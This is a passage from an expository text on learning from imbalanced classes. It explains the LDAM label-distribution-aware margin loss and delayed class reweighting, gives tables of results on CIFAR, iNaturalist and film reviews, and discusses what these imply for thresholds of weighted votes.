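The rule for L removes any guarantee about the positives, and the rule for the average of the class errors loosens the bound on L by about a third. The two theorems do not conflict, because most of the examples that count towards L are negatives.

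Cao and colleagues also propose a rule for a test set with known but unequal class proportions. They make the margin of class j proportional to (n′_j/n_j)^(1/4), where n′_j is the number of test examples in the class. Weighting the complexity terms by the test proportions and minimising as above gives margins proportional to (√n′_j)/n_j^(1/4) instead. Their rule is a heuristic in this setting, but it worked well in their tests, cutting the error from 31.0% to 14.4% on one long-tailed version of CIFAR-10.

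### Unequal margins on imbalanced data

To apply the rule to networks, Cao and colleagues modified the training loss and called the result LDAM, for "label-distribution-aware margin". It subtracts Δ = C/n_y^(1/4) from the score of an example's true class y before comparing it with the other scores, so a rare class must outscore the others by more. In the CIFAR experiments, they scaled C so that the largest Δ was 0.5.

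They combined it with a schedule for class weights. The network first trains with equal weights, and only after the learning rate drops does each class get a weight inversely proportional to its size. Cao and colleagues point out that, when a model can fit all the training data, logistic regression with little or no regularisation converges to the same maximum-margin solution whatever the class weights are, whereas changing the margins changes the solution.

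Their one experiment with two classes used film reviews, from which they removed 90% of the negative ones in training. The network was an LSTM, which reads a text word by word. This is the only one of their tables that gives the error on each class:

| Training method | Error on positive reviews | Error on negative reviews (rare) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.9% | 70.8% | 36.8% |
| Resampling to balance the classes | 7.1% | 45.9% | 26.5% |
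| Class weights from the start | 5.2% | 42.1% | 23.7% |
| LDAM and delayed class weights | 4.9% | 30.8% | 17.8% |

Error on the rare class fell by 40 points, while error on the common class rose by two. But the last row differs from the third in both its margins and its schedule, so the table doesn't show how much the margins contributed.

The image experiments have a better control. Cao and colleagues trained networks on versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 from which they had removed images to make some classes rare, and tested them on balanced data. Two series used the delayed weights, one with the same margin for every class and the other with LDAM. In the "step" versions, half of the classes are equally rare, and in the "long-tailed" versions, class sizes decrease exponentially. The ratio is the size of the largest class divided by that of the smallest. The last column shows how much the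 sum of the complexity terms would fall if the margins were proportional to class size to the power −1/4 and the total margin stayed fixed.

| Data and ratio | Equal margins | LDAM margins | Fall in error | Fall in complexity terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, long-tailed, 100 | 24.9% | 23.0% | 8% | 12% |
| CIFAR-10, long-tailed, 10 | 13.6% | 11.8% | 13% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, step, 100 | 27.7% | 23.1% | 17% | 21% |
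| CIFAR-10, step, 10 | 13.2% | 12.2% | 7% | 7% |
| CIFAR-100, long-tailed, 100 | 59.5% | 58.0% | 3% | 10% |
| CIFAR-100, long-tailed, 10 | 43.8% | 41.3% | 6% | 3% |
| CIFAR-100, step, 100 | 58.9% | 54.6% | 7% | 21% |
| CIFAR-100, step, 10 | 44.7% | 40.5% | 9% | 7% |

Unequal margins lowered the error in all eight settings, which supports giving rarer classes larger margins. The size of the gain does not follow the formula, however. On CIFAR-100, the two settings with the larger predicted falls in error improved no more than the others. We shouldn't expect close agreement, since the test error includes more than the complexity term, the total margin probably changed, and the derivation covers only two classes. The comparison also tries only the powers 0 and −1/4, so it doesn't show that −1/4 is better than, for example, −1/3.

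The delayed-weight schedule often mattered more than the margins. On the step version of CIFAR-10 with ratio 100, standard training had an error of 36.7%. The error was 28.4% with delayed weights alone, 27.7% with delayed weights and equal margins, and 23.1% with delayed weights and unequal margins. iNaturalist 2018 is a naturally imbalanced data set of 437,513 photographs of 8,142 species. Its error was 42.9% with standard training, 36.3% with delayed weights, 35.4% with LDAM and 32.0% with both. The iNaturalist experiments did not include a control with equal margins.

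Later methods build on these 2019 results. *Learning Imbalanced Datasets with Maximum Margin Loss* (Kang, Vu and Yoo, 2022) keeps the delayed schedule and tests two other ways of shifting the boundary with hard margins. It reports gains on the same kind of artificially imbalanced CIFAR data.

### From networks to votes

The experiments on unequal margins used neural networks, so their results apply only partly to weighted votes. Cao and colleagues assume that the complexity on each class shrinks like 1/√n_j. But the experiments with random labels showed that large image networks can have a complexity close to 1 even on 50,000 images, and the rarest CIFAR-10 classes here had 50. If the complexity is that high, the per-class bounds are vacuous for every choice of margins, and minimising them has no clear meaning. Larger margins on rare classes helped these networks, but perhaps for a reason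 the bounds do not capture.

A margin loss also changes the features that a network learns. For a vote that is already trained, the two-class rule changes only the threshold, which trades one class's error for the other's. We therefore cannot use the film-review result, a large gain on one class and a small loss on the other, to predict what the rule would do for a trained vote.

Shifting the threshold of a vote can even reduce the sum of the two margins. If we shift it by giving weight λ to the constant rule that always outputs +1, the other weights are multiplied by 1 − λ, and so is the sum of the margins. In the running example, with both margins at 0.3, reaching the ratio of 1.73 takes λ = 0.074. The margins become 0.35 and 0.20, and the average complexity term is 0.53, slightly worse than the original 0.52.

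Keeping the threshold outside the vote avoids most of this loss. If we fix in advance that the threshold may move by at most 0.08 either way, the complexity on the 1,000 positives rises by only 0.002 and the average term falls to 0.50, a gain of about 0.03. With nine negatives for each positive, the rule's effect on a vote's test errors would therefore probably be hard to detect. An experiment would be more likely to detect it with 100 or more negatives for each positive, using one fixed set of weak hypotheses and recording both class errors at each threshold.
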